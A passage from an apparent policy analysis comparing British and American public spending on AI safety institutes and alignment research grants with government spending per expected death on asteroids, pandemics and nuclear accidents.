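The bill would authorise $120 million over six years, but the centre might not be able to use all of it, because the provision creating the centre would expire five years after taking effect. If the bill became law in December 2026, that provision would expire in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032.

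The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its initials would go back to CAISI, which would make old and new budget figures even harder to tell apart. The bill's renaming is incomplete, because its new entry for the law's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

Other clauses would require the Commerce Department to report the centre's budget to two congressional committees every year. The department could also study how much money the centre needs and whether it should leave NIST. The centre could test systems under voluntary agreements with companies, but could not regulate them.

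Obernolte himself thought $20 million was too little. When the committee considered the bill, he offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. FedScoop reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, that the right amount would probably be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not endorse a figure.

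Even $100 million a year would leave the American multiple at about 480,000 for a 1% risk. It would also be ten times what the centre received in fiscal 2026, so hiring staff and spending the money would be much harder.

### The 2027 spending bills

Congress decides through its appropriation bills whether to fund any of these proposals. The House Appropriations Committee reported its version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), on 15 May 2026. Gates and Szakal put the House figure for NIST's laboratories at $725.4 million, $3.8 million below the administration's request. They did not show how much of that would go to the centre, so the similar totals do not mean that the House accepted the $28 million.

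The Senate took six months longer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November and marked as being for the committee's own use before members debate and amend it. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for all the departments and agencies in the bill. The committee also named AI among the fields it wants NIST and two other science agencies to support. Neither the total nor that general support sets the centre's budget.

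Before either bill can provide money, the Senate committee has to approve its version, the two chambers have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it. In mid-November, The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would debate its bills.

Congress had not passed any regular spending bill when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), President Trump signed a stopgap on 2 September that lasts until 11 December. Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's rate of spending. At $10 million a year, the centre would receive about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December.

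Congress may need another stopgap after that. In November, Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that the White House had sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in the next one, which would let chosen programmes spend more than they did the year before. Those Defense Daily described were for munitions, a new battleship and missile defence. Without an exception, a second stopgap would probably delay any increase for the centre too. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described science funding as still unsettled, with negotiations under way before the December deadline.

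The $27 million or $28 million request, the $20 million authorisation and the $100 million amendment are all proposals. Adding them together would make no sense, because Congress can use any of them as a guide to a single appropriation for 2027, or ignore them all.

### How published figures go wrong

In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million "will go to" the British AISI, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The law firm Pinsent Masons described it as a sum pledged by Rachel Reeves, then chancellor. Both gave the correct total but did not divide it by year. DSIT's later plans show that it is £60 million a year for four years. Adding the £240 million to the annual budgets would therefore count the same money twice and give £480 million for the period. Comparing it with the US centre's annual $10 million would exaggerate the difference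 fourfold.

The newly announced £120 million is additional, but someone who had learned that the £240 million was the existing budget under another name might assume the new money was too, and leave it out. The totals given for the wider AI package can also mislead, because they include support for AI companies and public services as well as security. HM Treasury quoted Julian David, the head of techUK, describing the measures before the Budget as a package of more than £600 million, and after the Budget techUK gave the total as more than £700 million.

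In the United States, the most common source of confusion is the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. Attributing it to the centre would make the centre's budget look at least five and a half times as large as it is. A letter to Congress from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than 20 other organisations correctly gave $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for the centre. But in a separate statement, ARI presented the $55 million as a maximum, writing that the 2026 bill "allots up to $55 million" for NIST's AI research and measurement, when Congress had written "no less than".

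Some of NIST's other AI spending may still contribute to safety, since better ways to measure how AI systems behave could help the centre's testers. A fair count of American safety spending could therefore include part of the remaining $45 million.

Comparing the two budgets also requires converting currencies. At about $1.33 to the pound, Britain's £60 million is $80 million, eight times the American budget of $10 million. This matches the Associated Press's description of the American budget as "about one-eighth" of Britain's. Dividing the figures without converting them gives a ratio of six. The AP published its comparison after Healey had announced the additional £120 million, so its ratio appears to leave out the new money.

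The ratio also depends on the year and the kind of figure used. It is nearly nine with AISI's £66 million for 2025/26, and about seven with AISI's £60 million and NIST's $11 million base for the centre. If AISI averages £90 million a year and the centre stays at $10 million, the ratio will be about 12. If Congress instead grants the centre $28 million, the ratio will be a little over four.

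## Public money for alignment research and what more of it could buy

Governments also fund alignment research through grants to universities, companies and non-profits, which are not included in the budgets of AISI and the US centre. The main British programmes come to about £100 million over several years, but only about a quarter of that is clearly for alignment. The American total is harder to establish because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has disclosed the size of individual awards in its newest programme but not the programme's overall cost.

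### British grants

AISI launched the Alignment Project, its main fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The other funders include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic organisations, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft. Less than £21.4 million of the total is therefore public money, because several of the other funders are also private.

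The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of system their training will produce and steer training towards a safer one.

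AISI's two earlier funds covered a wider range of problems. The government announced the first, the Systemic Safety Grants, in May 2024. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gives the total as £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winning projects. Only one, an Oxford study of how AI systems make hard choices, clearly aims at better-aligned decisions. A few others study how AI agents compete or cooperate. Most concern AI's effects on society, such as disinformation during emergencies, AI in the courts, and the privacy of people near someone wearing an AI device.

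The second was the £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists misuse, the protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI among the fund's subjects. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. Some of the money therefore probably goes to alignment, but the amount is unclear.

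The largest British programme, Safeguarded AI, has moved away from its original aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set it up with £59 million to show that developers could build powerful AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The original plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would need. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, then cancelled the award, according to the autumn 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

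ARIA made the change because AI had improved faster than the agency expected. It had hoped to offer a safer way of using powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. It concluded in an update, quoted in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that this assumption was false. The programme now pays mainly for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified. Such a proof might show that a payment system never releases money without the account holder's approval. ARIA's first major use for these tools is cybersecurity. Secure software could limit what an uncontrolled AI agent can break into, but it would not make the agent pursue better goals.

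### American grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's academic research, ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Cooper (2024) reported in June that the programme had awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. NSF described the aim as systems that are "both safe and resilient", which covers improving ordinary reliability as well as preventing loss of control.

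Some of this money came from a private funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If the whole grant went to these 11 projects, NSF contributed $5.9 million of its own. The last deadline for proposals under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

The main new programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026 with help from the US centre. DARPA (2026) traces it to an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The programme funds university research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), control (keeping a system within limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail). DARPA's *AI Forge* says the agency wants AI that the armed forces can rely on in dangerous settings.

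The programme still covers loss of control. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from the company that runs the programme's website, lists nine challenges for the second round of projects. Three are about control, including keeping AI agents within their authorised limits and controlling AI that does research on its own. Making military AI obey orders involves solving some of the same problems that researchers worried about extinction have to solve.

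In its request for information, DARPA said it expected to make "several" awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists a first-round limit of $1.5 million per award, plus computing costs. Five awards at that limit would cost $7.5 million a year before computing costs, less than Congress allowed for the US centre in fiscal 2026. The programme had no active projects in August 2026.

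NIST's AI work outside the centre, which had at least $45 million in fiscal 2026, may also include some safety research. ARI's letter to Congress listed interpretability and security as parts of NIST's AI work, but also support for innovation, so the share for safety is unknown.

| Programme | Main public funder | Amount | Dates | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AISI | £27 million, partly private | Launched July 2025 | Alignment and control |
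| Challenge Fund | AISI | £5 million | Opened March 2025 | Misuse, critical systems and human oversight |
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | £8.5 million | Announced May 2024 | Resilience of society and infrastructure |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | Running in 2026 | Verified software, mainly for cybersecurity |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | $10.9 million, partly private | Awarded by June 2024 | Safe and reliable systems |
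| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Up to $1.5 million a project in the first round | Launched June 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| AI work outside the US centre | NIST | At least $45 million | Fiscal 2026 | Research and measurement |

### How much is for loss of control

The four British programmes total £99.5 million. The Alignment Project, the only one devoted to keeping AI systems under human control, accounts for 27% of that. Safeguarded AI accounts for 59%, and its new emphasis on cybersecurity puts it closer to work on reliability and protection against attack. AISI's two earlier funds, which mix several purposes, make up the remaining 14%. If Safeguarded AI is classified by its original aim, the share addressing loss of control is at least 86%, so estimates of British alignment spending depend heavily on how this one programme is counted.

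The October 2026 Budget gave about four times as much to protection against biological threats as to the unit for rogue AI agents. The American programmes cannot be broken down this way because none publishes a separate figure for loss of control.

Adding these totals to the institutes' budgets could count some money twice. AISI's *Grants* presents the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants as AISI's own schemes, so the money for them probably comes from the institute's budget. A £5 million grant fund, for example, may already be included in AISI's £66 million for 2025/26. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project, so its contribution could appear in both its own accounts and the project's total. The safest method is to start with each public body's spending and subtract any money it received from another body on the list.

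### Private money and general AI research

Public and private spending on alignment are hard to compare because private funders pay for part of several public programmes. OpenAI provided 21% of the Alignment Project's money. If all of Open Philanthropy's grant went to NSF's 11 projects, it covered 46% of their cost.

The four British programmes total about $132 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is large for the field, since the two rough estimates of worldwide spending given earlier, one of them for 2024, are just under and just over $100 million a year. However, the programmes spread their money over several years, and the 2024 estimate may already include part of it.

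Companies often contribute computing power or access to models, which have no obvious cash value. The model credits for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory have a face value of up to about seven times the Alignment Project's total funding, but they may cost the companies less than that to provide, and they are for biosecurity rather than alignment research.

General AI research receives far more public money. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, plans to spend £1.58 billion on AI over the four years to March 2030. Its planned annual spending rises from £244 million in 2026/27 to £524 million in 2029/30, while DSIT's original plan held AISI's budget flat. The four British safety programmes together equal about 6% of UKRI's AI budget, and the Alignment Project alone equals less than 2%.

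Some of UKRI's money will also support safety. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities in the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, alongside aims such as training researchers and helping companies grow. The document gives no separate sum for this priority. Even if it did, the sum would not measure spending on alignment alone, because trustworthy AI can also mean protecting privacy or preventing discrimination.

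In the United States, NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, in partnership with Capital One and Intel. That is nine times what its safety programme awarded in June 2024. MacKenzie's *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS* reported that Congress was also preparing to give $30 million to a shared service that provides researchers with computing power and data. Researchers could use the service for alignment, but it is open to many kinds of AI research.

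### Whether researchers could use more money

The number of rejected applications gives some idea of how much more funding the field could absorb. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. For the Systemic Safety Grants, AISI received more than 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and funded 20.

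The 103 applications that reached a shortlist but received no money are the best candidates for extra spending. The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that rate would have cost about £18 million. The 62 unsuccessful proposals for systemic grants would have cost up to £12 million. Funding all 103 would have cost up to about £31 million, half of AISI's planned budget for 2026/27.

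Even that sum may be too high, because reviewers presumably rejected some of these proposals as weak. Jones's $100 billion, the more modest proposal from the economic models, is more than 2,000 times that sum. The bids support an increase of tens of millions of pounds but do not show that the field could use billions.

Advocates of much larger budgets can reply that researchers fit their proposals to the grants on offer. Few people would design a £20 million experiment for a fund that pays no more than £1 million. Universities might also train more alignment researchers if they expected the money to last. But AISI has not offered that certainty. When it announced the first awards, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. By August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

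AI Forge shows how a programme's rules can limit the supply of projects. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's request for information, but according to GovSignals, each university may submit only one proposal a round, only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and the lead researcher must give it at least a fifth of their working time. Relaxing these rules might produce more good proposals without a bigger budget. If each of the 129 institutions now taking part won one award at the first-round limit, the cost would be about $194 million, but writing a proposal worth funding is much harder than expressing interest.

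Grants also take time from experts who could be doing research. The Systemic Safety Grants needed more than 150 outside reviewers to produce the shortlist. Shortlisted applicants for the Alignment Project worked with AISI staff on their plans and budgets before other experts assessed them. If AISI doubled the number of grants without hiring more staff, it would have to give each project less attention or take people away from testing.

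Small organisations may struggle even after winning a Challenge Fund grant, because AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A university can cover wages in the meantime, but a new non-profit may have no reserves.

ARIA's cancelled award shows a different risk. ARIA had the £18 million and had paid teams to write proposals, but changes in AI undermined the reason for the project before the main work began. Because AI changes so quickly, funders may do better to commit money in stages than to promise a large sum for a fixed plan.

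### Staff, pay and computing power

Governments have to recruit from the same small group of people as AI companies. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave this as the reason the US centre needs more resources. FedScoop reported him as saying that testing experts could easily earn more at private companies, and that he wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

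The staffing figures in NIST's fiscal 2027 request work out at about $204,000 in pay and benefits for each new full-time employee, which gives an idea of what it can offer. Kratsios did not say how much more companies pay, so his testimony does not show how much public money would close the gap.

Higher pay would help AISI recruit, but it might not increase the total amount of alignment research. If AISI hires someone who would otherwise do the same work at a company, expertise moves from the company to the government. Public money adds more research when it brings in people from other fields. The Alignment Project tries to do this by supporting mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists.

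AISI has been able to compete for talent, recruiting more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated that AISI had more than three times the US centre's staff and almost six times its funding. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, put the centre's funding that year at about $15 million. That figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is separate from the $10 million Congress allocated. While it lasts, the loan lowers the American multiple for a 1% risk from 4.8 million to about 3.2 million.

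The US centre also has strong staff despite its size. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But a larger salary budget would do little to reassure candidates who remember that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director.

The government can spend money on computing power much faster than on recruitment. It allotted £36 million to upgrade a supercomputer at Cambridge, more than the Alignment Project's total of £27 million. That upgrade is for work in fields such as health care and environmental modelling, so it isn't alignment spending. But alignment researchers need the same kind of equipment to test ideas on large models, and AISI offers some of them computing credits because universities can rarely afford such experiments. More money for computing would therefore immediately help existing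 researchers who have experiments ready to run.

### What the institutes' testing has changed

Testing offers more direct evidence of results than research grants do, because testers can find a flaw in a model before millions of people use it. When AI companies release an important new model, they usually publish a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both included several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by the US centre.

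This suggests that AISI's larger budget has bought more useful testing, but the budget is only one possible explanation. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, so some of its findings may have stayed private. A system card is also not proof that the company fixed every flaw listed in it, or that its own staff would have missed the flaw without AISI. To measure the effect of testing, researchers would need to know which flaws each institute reported, which the company then fixed, and how much harm those flaws could have done.

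The flaws may also have little to do with extinction. Preventing a chatbot from helping a criminal break into a bank is worthwhile, but it provides little evidence about whether people could control a system more capable than they are. The evidence from testing is therefore stronger for misuse than for the extinction risk behind the large expected losses.

An institute also needs people in power to listen to it. The US centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model a few days before the administration forced the company to take it offline. Transformer found that the test results had little influence on that decision, which depended on a struggle among the president's advisers and officials. AISI appears to have more influence. It works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

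Congress could give the US centre more money without changing this. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thought $20 million a year would let it do similar work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". If he is right, doubling the budget would bring only a modest improvement unless the centre also gained more authority.

### Estimates of the effect on extinction

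No study measures how much any of these grants or tests lowers the chance of human extinction, and even a successful technique helps only if companies adopt it. AISI chose projects for the Alignment Project by relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the team's ability. These criteria are sensible, but they do not produce an estimate of how much risk a project removes.

The table gives rough estimates of what an extra $100 million would achieve, based on three published guesses about how effective spending is. The guesses come from Jones's baseline model, his simpler calculation, and Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package.

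| Assumption | Reduction in probability from an extra $100 million |
|---|---|
| Jones, baseline model, first dollars spent | One in 87 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | One in 4 million |
| Jones, simpler calculation | One in 14,500 |

The last row assumes that the world now spends $100 million a year, so an extra $100 million would double the total. The middle row also covers catastrophes that leave survivors, and it is an average across the whole package, most of which is for dangers other than AI. The three figures therefore do not measure exactly the same thing.

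Even so, the highest guess is about 6,000 times the lowest, and both come from the same economist. Changing the probability of extinction from 1% to 5% raises the expected loss only fivefold. Better evidence about what the money achieves would therefore be far more useful for deciding how much to spend than another survey of how likely extinction is.

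## How governments fund protection against other rare disasters

Governments may spend little on AI safety because they spend little on every unlikely catastrophe. Asteroid impacts, pandemics and nuclear accidents are useful comparisons because each has a published budget and enough evidence for a risk estimate. Dividing each budget by the deaths expected in an average year gives the spending per expected death. This ratio doesn't show how many of those deaths the money prevents, so it isn't the cost of saving a life. Like the earlier AI ratios, it counts only deaths in the country that pays.

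### Asteroids

NASA's planetary defence programme looks for asteroids and comets that might hit Earth and studies how to deflect them. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) puts the programme's funding at $296.7 million in fiscal 2024. Of that, $255.7 million was for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due for launch by June 2028. NASA expects the total to fall to about $80 million a year from fiscal 2028.

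Astronomers can estimate the danger of asteroid impacts because they can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) estimates that about 934 near-Earth objects are more than a kilometre wide, and that one of this size hits Earth about every 500,000 years. An object at least 50 metres wide hits about once every 1,000 years.

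*Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) converts these frequencies into deaths by simulating impacts of different sizes, speeds and locations and counting the victims of blast, heat, tsunamis and worldwide climate disruption. The average was 2,500 casualties a year worldwide from all hazardous objects and 180 from those that astronomers would not have found by 2023. Most of the total comes from very rare impacts that would kill a large part of humanity. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its share is roughly 100 expected deaths a year from all objects and seven from undiscovered ones.

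Much of the fall from 2,500 to 180 was cheap. NASA began a sustained search in 1998, aiming to find 90% of the objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and for the first dozen years it spent only $3 million to $5 million a year. Astronomers found most of the largest asteroids and calculated that they would miss Earth. NASA therefore removed much of the estimated risk without deflecting anything, on a budget smaller than the US AI centre's, which supports the critics' point that a small budget can be the right one.

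The next stage costs more. Stokes and colleagues valued the remaining risk at about $757 million a year. They found that a search for objects down to 140 metres wide would cost $750 million to $2 billion and reduce casualties from 180 a year to fewer than 80. They concluded that the benefits were well above the cost.

NASA's planetary defence programme has struggled for money. Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but it had found about 45% by April 2025 (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025). Funding constraints had delayed the NEO Surveyor telescope by two years and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant. The telescope's funding looks safer now that launch is near. Congress gave it $300 million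 for fiscal 2026, more than the White House had requested (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). The White House kept the telescope in its 2027 request while proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 46% (Dreier, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, 2026).

The government also requires NASA to alert the White House and Congress if an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, but by the end of February new observations had reduced the estimated chance to a negligible level. A similar rule for AI would be hard to apply because no comparable observations can show within weeks whether a 1% estimate is right.

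Expected deaths are an imperfect measure even for asteroids. A 2010 National Research Council report put them at 91 a year, about half the later estimate for undiscovered objects, according to Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. Boslough (2019) calls the measure "flawed and confusing" because a large disaster can lead to famine, migration and war that nobody can predict or quantify. The estimates for pandemics and nuclear accidents also leave out these effects.

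### Pandemics

The evidence on pandemic risk comes from past outbreaks. If a Covid-scale pandemic occurs once a century, the rate Shulman and Thornley use, the 1.3 million American deaths from Covid average out to 13,000 a year.

In fiscal 2019, the last full year before Covid, Congress provided about $3.1 billion for the main federal preparedness programmes. They covered the national medical stockpile, the development and purchase of vaccines and drugs, influenza planning, and grants to hospitals and state health departments. By fiscal 2024 they received about $4.2 billion, an increase of only about a tenth after inflation. Spending per expected death rose from about $240,000 to $320,000, and some of that money was for preparing for anthrax, smallpox and nuclear attacks.

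The British government's 2023 National Risk Register put the chance of a severe pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years, with up to 840,000 deaths in its reasonable worst case. That comes to between 8,400 and 42,000 expected deaths a year. The government's Biological Security Strategy, also from 2023, put spending on biological threats at about £1.5 billion a year. That is £36,000 to £180,000 per expected death, though the money also pays for protection against animal and plant diseases.

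Britain's spending on pandemic preparedness before Covid is harder to total because several departments shared the work. A larger budget might not have helped much if it had been spent on the existing plans. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it planned mainly for influenza.

### Nuclear accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. It requested $502.3 million for reactor safety in fiscal 2026, up from $484.9 million, although it planned to employ about 100 fewer people on that work. Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) gives the commission's total request as $971.5 million. By law the NRC must recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, apart from about $152 million for excluded activities, so taxpayers cover about 16% of the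 budget.

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve or power supply fails and calculate which combinations of failures would release radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one large early release per 100,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the roughly 95 American reactors would together have one such accident about every 1,050 years.

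The benchmark does not include a death toll. After Chernobyl, United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. If an American accident killed 4,000 people, the expected toll at the benchmark frequency would be about four deaths a year, and the NRC would be spending about $130 million per expected death. This is the roughest of the estimates because the benchmark is a limit, not a measured frequency, and experts dispute the Chernobyl toll.

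The $130 million looks extravagant only because the four deaths are those that remain with regulation in place. Without inspections and safety rules, there would presumably be more accidents. Spending per expected death therefore tends to be highest where protection already works. For asteroids, counting only undiscovered hazardous objects instead of all of them raises the figure from $2.9 million to $40 million per expected death on the same budget.

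### Whether AI is an outlier

The AI rows in the table spread each probability of extinction evenly over 100 years and use the institutes' budgets of $10 million and £60 million.

| Country and danger | Annual budget | Basis of risk estimate | Expected deaths a year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, asteroids, all hazardous objects | $297 million | Mathias and colleagues | 100 | $2.9 million |
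| US, asteroids, undiscovered objects | $297 million | Mathias and colleagues | 7 | $40 million |
| US, pandemics, fiscal 2019 | $3.1 billion | One Covid-scale pandemic a century | 13,000 | $240,000 |
| US, pandemics, fiscal 2024 | $4.2 billion | One Covid-scale pandemic a century | 13,000 | $320,000 |
| US, reactor accidents | $502 million | NRC benchmark and Chernobyl toll | 4 | $130 million |
| US, AI at 0.1% | $10 million | Assumed | 3,400 | $2,900 |
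| US, AI at 1% | $10 million | Assumed | 34,000 | $290 |
| US, AI at 5% | $10 million | Assumed | 170,000 | $59 |
| UK, pandemics | £1.5 billion | National Risk Register | 8,400–42,000 | £36,000–£180,000 |
| UK, AI at 0.1% | £60 million | Assumed | 690 | £87,000 |
| UK, AI at 1% | £60 million | Assumed | 6,900 | £8,700 |
| UK, AI at 5% | £60 million | Assumed | 34,500 | £1,700 |

In the United States, AI is an outlier at all three probabilities. Even at 0.1%, the government spends about 110 times as much per expected death on pandemics as on AI. Spending per expected death would be equal only if the chance of extinction from AI over the century were about one in 110,000. If all $55 million of NIST's AI funding were counted, rather than just the centre's share, the government would still spend about 20 times as much per expected death on pandemics as on AI at 0.1%.

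Whether Britain spends as much on AI as on pandemics, relative to the risk, depends on the probability of extinction from AI. AISI's planned budget falls within the pandemic range if that probability is between about 0.05% and 0.25%. At 1%, spending on AI is 4 to 20 times lower than spending on pandemics, and at 5% it is 20 to 100 times lower. If the extra £120 million raises AISI's average budget to £90 million a year, the top of the matching range rises to about 0.37%, close to the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of 0.38%. One could therefore reasonably say that Britain treats AI much like a pandemic if one accepts the superforecasters' estimate, but not the AI researchers' estimate of 5%.

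Pandemic protection also looks underfunded by the simple ratio. The United States spends $320,000 per expected pandemic death, about 1/44 of the official $14.2 million value of a statistical life. Governments seem to spend less than the expected loss on some rare disasters, so part of the AI gap is not specific to AI. But this general underspending cannot explain why the United States spends so much less on AI safety than on pandemics.

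The contrast with asteroids is even sharper for extinction alone. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in a million from an asteroid or comet and 10% from AI, the estimate Shulman and Thornley used. The United States spends about 30 times as much on planetary defence as on its AI centre, although Ord considers AI 100,000 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. However, much of the asteroid money goes to finding objects that could destroy a city or region but not the whole species.

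A government might reasonably spend less on AI safety because it gives expert judgements less weight than the known physics of asteroids or the record of past pandemics. But to justify the gap between American spending on AI and on pandemics, officials would have to divide a 1% risk estimate by about 1,100. That is like giving the estimate a 1-in-1,100 chance of being right and assuming there is no danger otherwise.

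A better reason to treat AI differently is that governments know less about what to buy. For planetary defence, they can buy a telescope and have a good idea of what it will find. Another way to fund AI safety is to charge AI developers for testing, as nuclear regulators charge reactor owners for inspections. A government could then have a much larger AI safety institute at little cost to taxpayers.

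### Why governments neglect rare disasters

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments spend too little on rare disasters, with asteroids among his main examples. Politicians serve short terms, so a disaster that happens once a century will probably strike when someone else is in office. Officials can focus on only a few problems and tend to ignore remote ones. Smaller countries wait for larger ones to deal with global dangers, and most people find very small probabilities hard to think about.

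Posner also suggested working backwards from a budget by dividing what a government spends by the loss it wants to avoid. The result is the probability at which the expected loss would equal the spending. For the US centre, using the official value of a life, that probability is about one in 480 million a year. This method has the same weakness as the simple ratio.

Sunstein's explanation in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) better accounts for the differences between dangers. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can remember an example (the availability heuristic), and nobody can remember an extinction the way they remember Covid. But Sunstein also describes "probability neglect", in which people forget how unlikely a disaster is if it is vivid enough. This may increase support for asteroid monitoring. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General, six in ten Americans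 called it a top priority for NASA, although earthquakes kill hundreds of times as many people as asteroids in an average year. Frightening stories about AI could also lead a government to spend too much on AI safety.

If spending on preparedness depends on memories of recent disasters, it should rise after a disaster and then fall. American preparedness grants to state health departments followed that pattern. Congress provided about $940 million in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, but only $675 million in 2019. Voters may encourage this. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, and estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

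No such correction is possible after extinction, so governments would have to learn from smaller disasters, such as the AI incidents of 2026. Even a dramatic warning may affect a budget less than it appears to. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Two months later NASA asked Congress to double its asteroid search budget to $40 million, but it tied the increase to a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit.

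## Whether budgets followed warnings, incidents or other aims

A budget that rises soon after a warning may have risen for other reasons, as NASA's request after the Chelyabinsk meteor shows. The same caution applies to the claim that British and American officials began talking about extinction without acting on it. Testing that claim requires deciding what would count as empty rhetoric, then comparing the dates of warnings, incidents and decisions.

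### Symbols, talk and spending

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that governments often calm the public with symbols. Most people have only vague worries about a problem and little time to follow it, so a new law or agency may reassure them whatever it does. Organised groups with money at stake watch the details and get more of what they want. Edelman cited American antitrust law, which soothed public anger at big business while enforcement stayed weak. Applied to AI, his theory predicts visible measures that leave developers largely unrestricted.

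Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, showed in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) how words and actions can differ without anyone lying. When groups want incompatible things from a government, it can satisfy one group with statements and another with actions. The statements can even make the opposite action easier, because the first group has already received something.

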